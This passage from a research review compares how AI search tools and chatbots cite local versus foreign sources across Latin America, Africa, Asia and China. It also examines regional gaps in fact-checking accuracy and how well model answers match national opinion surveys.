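Suppose a tool answers three questions about Peru. For the first two it returns CNN and the Peruvian radio network RPP, and for the third it returns CNN and the Lima newspaper *El Comercio*. Half the outlets in each response are Peruvian, so the domestic share is 50%. The first two responses cite the same two outlets, so an outlet picked at random from one will match an outlet picked at random from the other with probability 2/4. The other two pairs of responses have only CNN in common, so their probability is 1/4. The average across the three pairs is 1/3, and the effective number of outlets is its inverse, 3. If the tool had returned another Peruvian newspaper in place of CNN, the domestic share would be 100% but the effective number would still be 3.

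The table shows the effective number of outlets for news within a single country.

| System | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 31.1 | 40.1 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 15.7 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 47.7 | 44.6 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 17.4 | 38.7 | 34.7 |
| Google | 24.3 | 31.3 | 65.2 | 79.9 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 49.4 | 78.4 | 87.1 |
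| Yahoo | 44.9 | 40.3 | 78.6 | 82.6 |

For questions in English, every model drew on a narrower range of outlets than every search engine. For questions in the local language, the results were mixed. Kerche and colleagues single out Grok for the diversity of its sources in local languages, but within a country it clearly beat only Google. Grok did better when they pooled all nine countries, giving diaspora users 148.8 effective outlets, compared with 128.3 from Bing, the most diverse search engine.

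GPT-4o mini's numbers are low partly because of how Kerche and colleagues counted sources. They could see only the sources this model cited, but counted every page the other systems returned, up to ten per query for the search engines. Shorter lists lower the effective number. For example, if every response includes CNN and no other outlet appears twice, the effective number is 4 with two outlets per response and 100 with ten.

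On average, 41.3% of the news that search engines returned to local users was domestic, and all four models returned a smaller share. The next table shows each model's difference from the search engine average, in percentage points.

| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
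| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

A local user who switched from a search engine to one of these models would therefore see roughly 30% to 38% domestic news. For the other three user types, some models returned more domestic news than search engines and some returned less. Three of the differences (Claude's for tourists and foreigners, and GPT-4o mini's for diaspora users) are small enough to be due to chance. So the audit supports the claim that AI search shows less domestic news to people who ask about their own country in their own language, but not to everyone who asks about Latin America.

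The domestic share averaged more than 50% on every system only in Brazil and Argentina. It generally rose with the number of web addresses registered under a country's own domain ending. GPT-4o mini returned more domestic news than Google to local users in Peru and El Salvador. Google's share was easy to exceed in Peru, because it differed from the other search engines' by more than 20 points and was apparently much lower.

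The 41.3% domestic share doesn't mean that the other 58.7% of results should have been local. Of the 1,901 events, 771 involved more than one country. For a Texas court ruling on deporting Venezuelans, an American newspaper may be as close to the event as a Venezuelan one. Some questions had little to do with the country they were filed under. Kerche and colleagues' examples include one filed under Mexico about a weekend festival in the Quad Cities, on the border of Iowa and Illinois, and one under Brazil about a hostage held by Hamas. Such questions lower every system's domestic share, so they distort the 41.3% more than they distort the gaps between systems.

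A more serious limitation is that all four models were old, small or both by the time the audit appeared. The paper's charts label OpenAI's model "GPT-4o", but the settings list the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was Anthropic's small model of late 2024. The researchers also used programming interfaces, which may search differently from the consumer apps. The audit therefore cannot show what someone in Lima sees today. Still, products given the same questions differed by as much as eight points in how much local news they returned, so a company's choices probably matter as well as the supply of local pages.

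### Health questions in English and other languages

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. For *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, an audit published in September 2026, Zha and Chang took the ten most searched questions on each of 12 health topics, including diabetes, abortion and acupuncture. In May 2026 they submitted all 120 questions to Google in English, setting the location to each of eleven countries. They repeated the questions in Chinese, Japanese or Korean for four of those countries and for China, where they used the search engine Baidu because the state blocks Google. The 1,920 queries produced 11,944 citations.

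For questions in English, local sources made up 48.2% of citations in Australia, 41.3% in the United Kingdom, 33.7% in the United States and 27.7% in Canada. The share was lower in Singapore (11.5%), Norway (8.5%), India (2.3%) and Nigeria (0.2%). The Norwegian figure is weak evidence of what most Norwegians see, since they would normally search in Norwegian, which Zha and Chang did not test.

Changing the language had a large effect.

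| Country | Local share, English question | Local share, other language | Ratio | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% | 3.5 | 40.9 |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% | 3.5 | 28.7 |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% | 9.2 | 37.5 |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% | 13.5 | 33.7 |

Zha and Chang summarise this as a 3.5- to 13.5-fold rise when the country's official language replaces English. That description fits Japan and South Korea. But they translated the questions only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the Malaysian and Singaporean questions were presumably in Chinese. Malaysia's official language is Malay, and English is one of Singapore's four official languages. The audit therefore doesn't show what a Malay speaker would get. The Malaysian result is arguably more interesting than the summary suggests, because even a minority language brought up many more local pages than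 English did.

The user's location had little effect on which countries' sources were cited. Google received a South Korean location with every English question from that country, yet 97% of the citations went to sites without a Korean web address. This is probably largely because retrievers prefer pages in the language of the question. A Korean doctor who searches in English out of habit may therefore miss Korean guidelines without choosing to use foreign sources.

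### What country domains miss

In their audit, Zha and Chang counted a source as local only if its web address had the country's own ending, such as .in for India or .ng for Nigeria. But many local sites use .com, including those of Apollo Hospitals, one of India's largest hospital groups, and *The Punch*, a major Nigerian newspaper. If an AI Overview cited either one for a user in its home country, Zha and Chang would count the source as non-local.

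The rule was broader for the United States, where sites rarely use the national ending. Zha and Chang counted .gov and .edu addresses as American and added several well-known institutions by name, including the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, but made no such exception for Indian hospitals. If 10 of every 100 sources in the Indian answers were Indian sites ending in .com, India's true share would be 12.3% instead of 2.3%. Counting local .com sites would raise other countries' shares too, but probably by less where local institutions mostly use the national ending, as in Australia and Britain.

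YouTube causes a similar problem because its web addresses don't show who made a video. It was the most cited domain in the United States and in many other countries. Across all countries, the English answers cited the channel MedSurge India 28 times and that of a Toronto hospital network 34 times. The audit counted these citations under youtube.com, so it did not attribute them to India or Canada.

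These omissions also affect the comparison between languages. South Korea's ratio of 13.5 is based on a share of only 2.7% in English, so a small correction changes it greatly. If the audit missed three percentage points of local sources in both languages, the shares would be 5.7% in English and 39.4% in Korean, and the ratio would fall to 6.9. The ratio could also be too low, because Naver, South Korea's largest search and blogging platform, uses a .com address, and answers in Korean are more likely to cite it than answers in English. The rise in percentage points is more reliable than the ratio, and it exceeds 28 points in all four countries.

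Kerche and colleagues' method identifies the country of many .com sites because it also uses registration records, visitor traffic and manual checks. The 500 sites they checked by hand supplied 84.3% of the news sources they collected. Most of the remaining errors probably involve small outlets, such as a provincial Colombian newspaper whose .com registration record shows its American registrar's address.

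The audits also used different denominators, so the 41.3% for Latin America and the 2.3% for India are not directly comparable. Kerche and colleagues counted only news sites, while Zha and Chang counted every citation, including those to government pages, hospitals and videos.

### Humanitarian crises in ten African countries

For the African Humanitarian AI Citation Index, Sean Whitehead asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity about subjects such as displacement, food shortages and access to aid in ten African countries. According to the African Arguments article *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible*, organisations based in the country concerned received 5.5% of the 1,083 citations he could verify. United Nations agencies and other multilateral bodies received 68.8%.

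Capital Newspaper's *Ethiopian evidence rarely cited in AI answers on humanitarian crises* (2026) reports that the top five publishers received 40.3% of all citations. UNICEF had 136 citations and the UN refugee agency had 100.

Kenyan organisations supplied 31 of the 60 local citations. If each country accounted for about a tenth of all citations, about 29% of Kenya's citations were local, compared with 3% for the other nine countries combined. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had no local sources among 100 citations. Sudan also had none, and Somalia had one.

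Whitehead asked every question in English. This may explain part of the pattern, since Kenyan institutions publish in English, while Congolese ones mostly use French and Sudanese ones Arabic. The health audit suggests that questions in French would have brought up more Congolese sources, but he did not test this. Language cannot be the whole explanation, because many of Ethiopia's official and academic publications are in English, yet only 4 of ChatGPT's 81 citations about Ethiopia were to Ethiopian sources. Many humanitarian organisations also have their regional offices in Kenya, which may contribute to the pattern.

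He also could not capture every source, because some tools did not show them all. To check whether this affected the results, he separately analysed ChatGPT's answers to 90 questions, for which he had complete source lists. Local organisations received 7.2% of those citations and multilateral bodies 70.9%, so missing data is unlikely to have created the pattern.

A low share does not prove that the tools passed over good local evidence. As Capital Newspaper notes, measuring that would require a list of the relevant local sources the tools could have found for each question. Without that list, nobody can tell whether Congolese organisations had published nothing suitable or the tools had cited UNICEF instead of suitable Congolese sources.

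Counting citations by publisher can also hide local work. A UN report on displacement in eastern Congo may be based on counts by provincial officials and interviews by Congolese aid workers, but the citation goes to the UN. International agencies could make some of this work visible by linking to the local research they use, as African Arguments recommends.

Whitehead (2026), in *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?*, reports that 28 of the 33 answers that cited a local source also cited the United Nations. Readers who saw a local account could therefore usually compare it with an international one, while most other readers saw only an international account.

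### Chinese assistants

Chinese products show that AI search does not have to lean towards English. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten assistants in March 2026. The table shows how many of the web domains each assistant cited had Chinese titles.

| Assistant | Company's home country | Domains with Chinese titles |
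|---|---|---|
| Qwen | China | 96% |
| Wenxin | China | 94% |
| Yuanbao | China | 76% |
| Doubao | China | 59% |
| Perplexity | United States | 50% |
| DeepSeek | China | 46% |
| Kimi | China | 37% |
| Grok | United States | 25% |
| Google AI | United States | 25% |
| ChatGPT | United States | 24% |

An assistant that cited sources in the language of each question would be near 50%. By that rough standard, ChatGPT leans towards English about as much as Yuanbao leans towards Chinese. DeepSeek and Kimi are exceptions among the Chinese assistants, since more than half of the domains they cited had English titles. The figures count each domain once, no matter how often an assistant cited it. A page with a Chinese title may also come from Taiwan or Singapore.

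Part of the difference arises because companies' AI tools favour the companies' own platforms. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites that Baidu owns or is closely affiliated with, and ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's. Those shares are more than 13 times what the same sites received from the other assistants. Google similarly relies on YouTube for health answers. Favouring a company's own platforms also gives users more material from the country where those platforms are popular, whether or not anyone intended a national preference.

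*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that only 12.9% of citations went to the official sites of brands and businesses, while much of the rest went to media sites and content platforms. A Chinese-language citation is therefore often a post on a large commercial platform. The audits count such a post as local, but it may come from an anonymous author with no special knowledge of the subject.

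### When an international source is the better one

A higher share of domestic sources is not always better. For medical facts that are the same everywhere, a World Health Organization page may be better than a local clinic's blog. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, found that citation quality fell when mental health questions were not in English. Zha and Chang did not assess quality, so some of the extra local sources in their audit may have been worse than the foreign ones they replaced.

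Sometimes the people with first-hand knowledge of an event are outside the country where it happened. In one question, Kerche and colleagues asked who, according to his family, had campaigned for the release of an American veteran detained in Venezuela. The first six sources in Grok's answer were five American news organisations and an Indian newspaper. An audit by country would count none of these sources as Venezuelan, but the family was American and American reporters could most easily speak to them.

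International sources are also valuable where reporters cannot work freely. Under a repressive government, a domestic outlet may only repeat the official account, which a newsroom in exile can contradict. Domestic source share is a poor measure in this case, because the government newspaper counts fully as domestic while the exiled journalists may count as foreign. The UN is also useful in conflicts that cross borders, because it can combine figures from several countries. A ministry in Chad can count the Sudanese refugees in its own camps, but not those in Egypt and South Sudan.

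A foreign source can be useless or dangerous when the answer depends on local law or services. Someone who asks about abortion needs to know what is legal where they live, and someone in crisis needs a phone number that works in their country. Zha and Chang cite a study in which Google showed a crisis hotline for 53% of suicide-related searches in English and 13% of those in Spanish. Local reporting is just as important for events that foreign news agencies don't cover.

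No single share of domestic sources would suit all of these questions. An auditor could sort the questions first and expect a local source only where the answer depends on local law, services or events. Whitehead rejects quotas for the same reason, and argues that strong local evidence should have a reasonable chance of being seen. For many disputed or fast-changing events, the best answer would cite both local and non-local sources. Most answers in his index that cited a local source also cited a non-local one.

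### What disclosure rules could reveal

Auditors can study only what a tool displays or returns. Kerche and colleagues could not see the pages that GPT-4o mini read but did not cite, and Whitehead could not recover every source from some tools. Ordinary users also learn little from the links. Zha and Chang cite research in which people opened a source from an AI Overview only about 1% of the time.

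European law may soon give researchers more data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

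By January 2027, OpenAI must begin to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. These include risks to media pluralism, so Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. The law also lets approved researchers request internal data to study such risks, and gives others a right to the service's publicly accessible data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the right to request internal data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

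The most useful data would be the full list of pages the search tool returned for each question, alongside the pages the answer cited. If a European user asked ChatGPT about a strike in Peru and got only American and Spanish sources, this data would show whether the search had returned Peruvian newspapers that the model didn't cite. If it hadn't, the cause would lie in the query, the ranking or the index. Researchers could also use questions from real users instead of ones a language model wrote from headlines.

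The law concerns risks within the EU, so it probably gives researchers no right to the records of users in Lima or Nairobi. ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching, and it is unclear how far the designation covers those answers, which have no retrieved sources to disclose. Researchers who obtained a list of web addresses would still have to work out which country each publisher belongs to.

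OpenAI and its competitors could publish, without waiting for a request, how many times their tools cited each domain in the past month, broken down by country and query language. These totals would reveal little about individual users if the companies left out very small numbers. A Kenyan newspaper could then see how often the tools cite it when Kenyans ask in Swahili and when they ask in English. The regular monitoring that Kerche and colleagues propose would no longer require tens of thousands of simulated searches.

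## How accuracy and viewpoints in answers differ by region

An answer's accuracy does not depend only on whether its sources are local or foreign, so researchers have also examined the answers themselves for accuracy and for how closely they match what people in different countries think.

### Fact-checking claims from six regions

In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 600 claims from the Global-Liar dataset, with 100 each from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and North America. Half the claims were true and came from leading news outlets in each region, and the other half were false and came from AFP's fact-checks. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong.

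Each model checked the claims under three conditions: from its stored knowledge alone, with a tool for looking up Wikipedia articles, and with the text of the article each claim came from. The table compares accuracy for the Global North (Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific) and the Global South (the other three regions).

| Model | Condition | North | South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
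| GPT-4o | No documents | 74.7% | 55.3% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | Source article | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No documents | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia | 63.0% | 34.0% | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Source article | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | No documents | 89.0% | 75.3% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | Wikipedia | 88.3% | 72.0% | 16.3 |
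| Llama 3.3 | Source article | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1.4 |

Coelho and colleagues conclude that access to Wikipedia widened the gap in accuracy between northern and southern claims. The gap doubled for Claude and grew slightly for Llama, but stayed at about 19 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply on both groups of claims, however, so the same gap was larger in relative terms. GPT-4o was 74% as accurate on southern claims as on northern ones without documents, and 55% as accurate with Wikipedia.

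Most of these losses were "unclear" answers. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o answered "unclear" to 396 of the 600 claims, up from 184 without it, and Claude to 285, up from 49. When the models gave a verdict, they were at least as accurate as before. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 97% of the time with Wikipedia and 94% without it, and Claude's were right 92% of the time in both conditions. The models apparently answered "unclear" because Wikipedia lacked the information. An "unclear" answer does less harm than a wrong one, but a fact-checking system that gives it for most African claims is of little use in Africa.

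The gap nearly disappeared when the models had the source article, but the article also gave them the verdict. For a false claim, the article was the AFP fact-check that called it false. This condition therefore tests reading more than fact-checking. It shows that the models could read a text about an African claim almost as well as one about an American claim, so poor comprehension can't explain the gaps in the other conditions.

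Africa accounts for much of the difference between North and South. Without documents, Claude scored 66% on African claims, compared with 82% for Latin America, 85% for the Middle East and 87% for Asia-Pacific. Leaving Africa out would reduce Claude's North–South gap from 14.3 points to 8.5.

Differences between languages don't follow the same pattern. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-3.5's error rate was 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German, but 41.9% in Polish, 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models on the claims it gave a verdict for, at 73.3%. But it gave no verdict on 43% of all claims, so it correctly judged only about 42% of the whole dataset, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged about 57%.

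### Regional accuracy in 2026

All the models in those two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Chatbots with built-in web search have since become much more accurate, and their regional gaps look different.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4, over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from the latest stories on each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly. Their average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but only 79.3% for Hindi, where all six chatbots did worst. Without GPT-4o mini, by far the weakest chatbot, the daily error counts imply an accuracy of about 84% for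 Hindi and 92% to 95% for the other services.

Retrieval caused more than 70% of the errors, with the chatbot finding either nothing relevant or a page on the same subject with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language maritime sources put the figure at 10–12%. Chatbots that relied on the English sources got the question wrong. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet.

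The two figures may count different things, so the BBC's is not necessarily better. Some of the Hindi gap therefore reflects disagreement between sources, and some reflects BBC Hindi's choice of stories. It runs more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots answered questions about these less accurately in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

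Accuracy on questions from BBC Afrique was within about two points of accuracy on those from the American service, a much better result for Africa than in Global-Liar. But the BBC's stories are easy to find online and other outlets often repeat them, so news that only a local paper in Senegal has covered would be a harder test. The answer options also helped, since accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the researchers removed them from one day's questions.

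Other 2026 results show how much regional comparisons depend on test design. *ListQA* (2026), which asks models for lists of facts, takes 78% of its questions from material about North America. The models did worst on Africa and Asia, but those questions barely affected the overall score. Most models did better on South America than on any other region outside the United States, so accuracy is not low across the whole Global South.

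*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with four open models making up more statistics about Global North countries than about Global South ones. The paper attributes this partly to its scoring, which accepted any answer within 10% of the true value. It argues that this favoured countries with few patents or publications, which is debatable because 10% of a small number leaves little room for error.

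Retrieval also helps some regions more than others. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write articles based on false claims. Checking the claims against retrieved documents cut the number of such articles by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between languages and regions. The researchers attribute this variation to unequal access to good sources.

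### How to measure viewpoints

Accuracy tests need a correct answer, and many questions don't have one. If a user asks a model whether a government should approve a mine, researchers can only measure which perspectives the model's answer includes and how much space each one gets.

Researchers first list the positions people hold, using material in every relevant language, because coders cannot count a position missing from the list. At least two coders then label each passage in the retrieved sources, and each statement in the answer, with the position it expresses. The coders need written rules and a category for neutral text, since the people who labelled Wikipedia paragraphs for Li and colleagues often disagreed about which claimant a paragraph favoured. Finally, the researchers compare both sets of labels with a reference distribution of how much space each position should get.

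Suppose that a chatbot answers a question about a planned lithium mine in a South American country. Some people want the government to approve the mine, some would approve it only with the consent of nearby communities, and others want it rejected. In the sources, 20 passages take a position: 12 for approval, 6 for approval with consent, and 2 for rejection. In the answer, 20 statements do, and they divide 8, 8 and 4. A simple measure of the distance from a reference is

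d = ½ Σ |aᵢ − rᵢ|

where aᵢ is the share of position *i* in the sources or the answer, and rᵢ is its share in the reference. If d is 30%, then 30% of the statements would have to change position to match the reference. The table compares the sources and the answer with four invented references.

| Distribution | Approve | Approve with consent | Reject | Distance from sources | Distance from answer |
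|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sources | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | – |
| Answer | 40% | 40% | 20% | – | – |
| National survey | 35% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Local media | 55% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Experts | 20% | 70% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Equal space | 33% | 33% | 33% | 27% | 13% |

The sources were almost perfectly balanced when measured against local media, and the generator made the answer worse. But the sources were skewed when measured against any of the other references, and the generator corrected part of the skew. Readers therefore learn very little from a single distance unless the auditor explains the choice of reference.

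### Which reference to use

A national survey is the best guide to what a population thinks because it includes people who never publish anything. But its totals can hide the views of the people a decision affects most. If 2% of a country's population lives near a proposed mine and 90% of them oppose it, they add only 1.8 percentage points to the national total against it. Nationality is also only one influence on opinion. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with a survey of 29 European countries and Israel, and considers respondents' other social characteristics as well as where they live.

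Surveys also go out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with two decades of World Values Survey results from 40 countries. The models generally placed a country close to its latest survey position but lagged several years behind it, and they rarely reproduced a reversal in a country's values. A model could therefore match a 2018 survey closely and still misrepresent the same country in 2026.

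Local media are a useful reference for checking whether a chatbot gives a fair picture of a country's public debate, but they are a poor one if the government controls the press or if, in a debate about a mine, the mine's owner also owns the main newspapers. The share of an answer's sources that are domestic has the same weakness as a measure.

Experts, not opinion polls, are the right reference for whether the mine would lower the water table, but they have no special authority on whether the jobs would justify the loss of water. A panel of experts can also be geographically skewed. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI and found that the United States accounted for 48.7% of them by first author. Auditors who recruited the best-known researchers in that field would get a largely American panel.

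Giving each position equal space is attractive because it requires no data, but the result depends on how the coders divide the positions. If they split "reject" into opposition over water and opposition over land rights, the opponents' proper share rises from a third to a half.

Giving both sides equal space is also wrong when the facts are settled. An answer about whether 5G causes COVID-19 should not spend half its length arguing that it does. Dividing the space according to a survey would be no better, even in a country where a quarter of people believed the claim. The answer can explain that many people believe it, and why, without treating it as equally well supported. Questions like the one about the mine mix facts with values, so coders should separate the two, then check the factual statements against the evidence and compare the value judgements with a survey or the local debate.

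### Comparisons with national opinion surveys

Researchers often compare model answers with national surveys because the data already exist. The comparisons below tested models without web search, so the results reflect stored knowledge and may not hold for answers based on retrieved pages.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They measured the distance between a model's answer and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each model's answers were to people's answers than when it was asked in English with no country named. Negative numbers mean the answers were further away.

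| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model answers as a person from the country | Model predicts such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language of the question did not help three of the four models, so someone who asks in Arabic won't necessarily get an answer closer to what Arabic speakers think. GPT-5.4 did much better when asked to predict what a person from the country would say, which reduced its distance from 0.343 to 0.270.

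Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because a model gives one answer where a population gives many. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, a model that says yes is still 0.38 away from them, although no single answer would be closer. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a chatbot should adapt its opinions to the user's country.

Models also make countries look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday actions were. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were only 43% to 49% as large as those in the survey.

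The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given action. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Asking in local languages improved the estimates only modestly. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic.

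When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The ratings were not as close to Americans' actual survey answers. When they were compared with the survey answers from each society, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90, depending on the model.

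Models often perform worse for poorer countries in these comparisons, but poverty may not be the cause. Eriksson and colleagues found larger errors for less developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once they accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models predict what people in 125 countries believed about others' willingness to pay for climate action. The best predictions were off by about five percentage points on average, and accuracy was lower for countries with lower incomes and less internet access.

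The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of survey. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models with Pew Research Center surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories. One of their scores, which they call representativeness, is the average, over all questions, of

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options and W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match people's. GPT-4o mini scored 95.2% on questions that did not concern religion and 90.2% on those that did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%.

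A model can score high without any information about public opinion. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options. A model that gave each option 25% would be half a step away on average and would score 83%. The weakness on religion also depends on which measure is used. By the paper's two main measures, which ignore the order of the options, Gemini came slightly closer to public opinion on religious questions than on others.

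Small changes in a prompt can also change the results. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) placed models on a map of cultural values that researchers use to compare countries. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, random variation and rewording mattered more than the differences between models.

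That comparison is harsh, because models that share a Western outlook will differ little from one another, however steady each one is. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the half of the map that emphasises self-expression, as earlier studies had found. The models' general lean towards self-expression is therefore better established than any model's exact position.

### How varied models' claims are

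Another approach needs no reference distribution. It counts how many different things models say about a subject. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, many of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They used 200 differently worded prompts per topic and collected 1.7 million answers. A language model split these into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then calculated diversity as

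D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If 100 groups are equally common, D is 100, and it falls as a few groups come to dominate. In the mine example, the sources have a diversity of 2.5 and the answer 2.9, out of a maximum of 3.

Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, but none matched an ordinary web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Letting models use retrieved web pages raised their diversity by about 657 from a base of 940.

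The gain from retrieval was larger for topics from some countries, including the United States, India, France and China. It tended to be larger where the search results were more varied (correlation 0.73). Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, which may have narrowed the results for other countries.

They also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the models reproduced significantly more of the variety in the English articles than in the local ones, and the other three showed no significant difference. All the prompts were in English, so the result is weak evidence of what a Russian or Brazilian user would get in their own language.

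Diversity does not measure whether the claims are true or who holds them. A model that invents a new date for a battle in every answer will score higher than one that always gives the right date. Such errors may partly explain why small models scored higher than large ones, although Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves. The measure also doesn't reflect which positions are most common. If the sources on the mine were 60% for rejection and 10% for approval instead of the reverse, their diversity would still be 2.5.

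### Whether web search adds local knowledge

Web search can give a model facts it lacks, but it can also bring in stereotypes. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested both effects in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash about 34,000 English multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries, with and without Google search. Search raised the model's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. For example, the model chose Real Madrid as the country's most popular sports team without search, but correctly chose "coffee", which stands for the club Ethiopian Coffee, with search.

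The researchers then tested for stereotypes with about 4,600 questions, such as which of four nationalities a person has if they are "a fighter". The only correct answer was that one can't tell. Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it. A search for such a phrase may well return pages that repeat the stereotype, and the model can then wrongly use them as evidence.

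Search did not make longer answers seem more culturally informed either. Gemini wrote stories set in each of the ten countries, with and without search, and nine people from each country rated them. The ratings did not differ significantly, partly because Gemini sometimes used the search results to write a summary instead of a story, which the raters marked down. A convincing story about a family meal in Addis Ababa also depends on many small details that a single search is unlikely to return, whereas a correct answer about a football club requires only one fact.

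## How to trace a skew to retrieval, annotation or the model

When a chatbot with web search explains who invented radio and mentions only Guglielmo Marconi, several things could be responsible. The search may have returned only pages that credit Marconi. Annotators may have marked "Marconi" as the correct answer in data that developers used to train the model. Or the model may have learned the Marconi account from its original training text and would repeat it whatever the search returned. The answer would read the same in each case, but adding Russian pages to the search index would help only if the search was the problem.

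A system can give a balanced answer even when its parts are skewed. If the model leans towards one country and the retrieved documents lean towards another, the two skews can offset each other by accident, and the balance will disappear when the developer changes either one.

To find the cause, researchers change one part of the system, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

| What researchers change | What they keep fixed | What a different answer indicates |
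|---|---|---|
| Remove all documents | Question and model | The documents influenced the answer |
| Replace the English documents with a multilingual set | Question and model | The choice of documents matters |
| Reorder the documents | Question, model and documents | Ranking matters even when the pages are the same |
| Delete one document | Question, model and other documents | The answer depended on that document |
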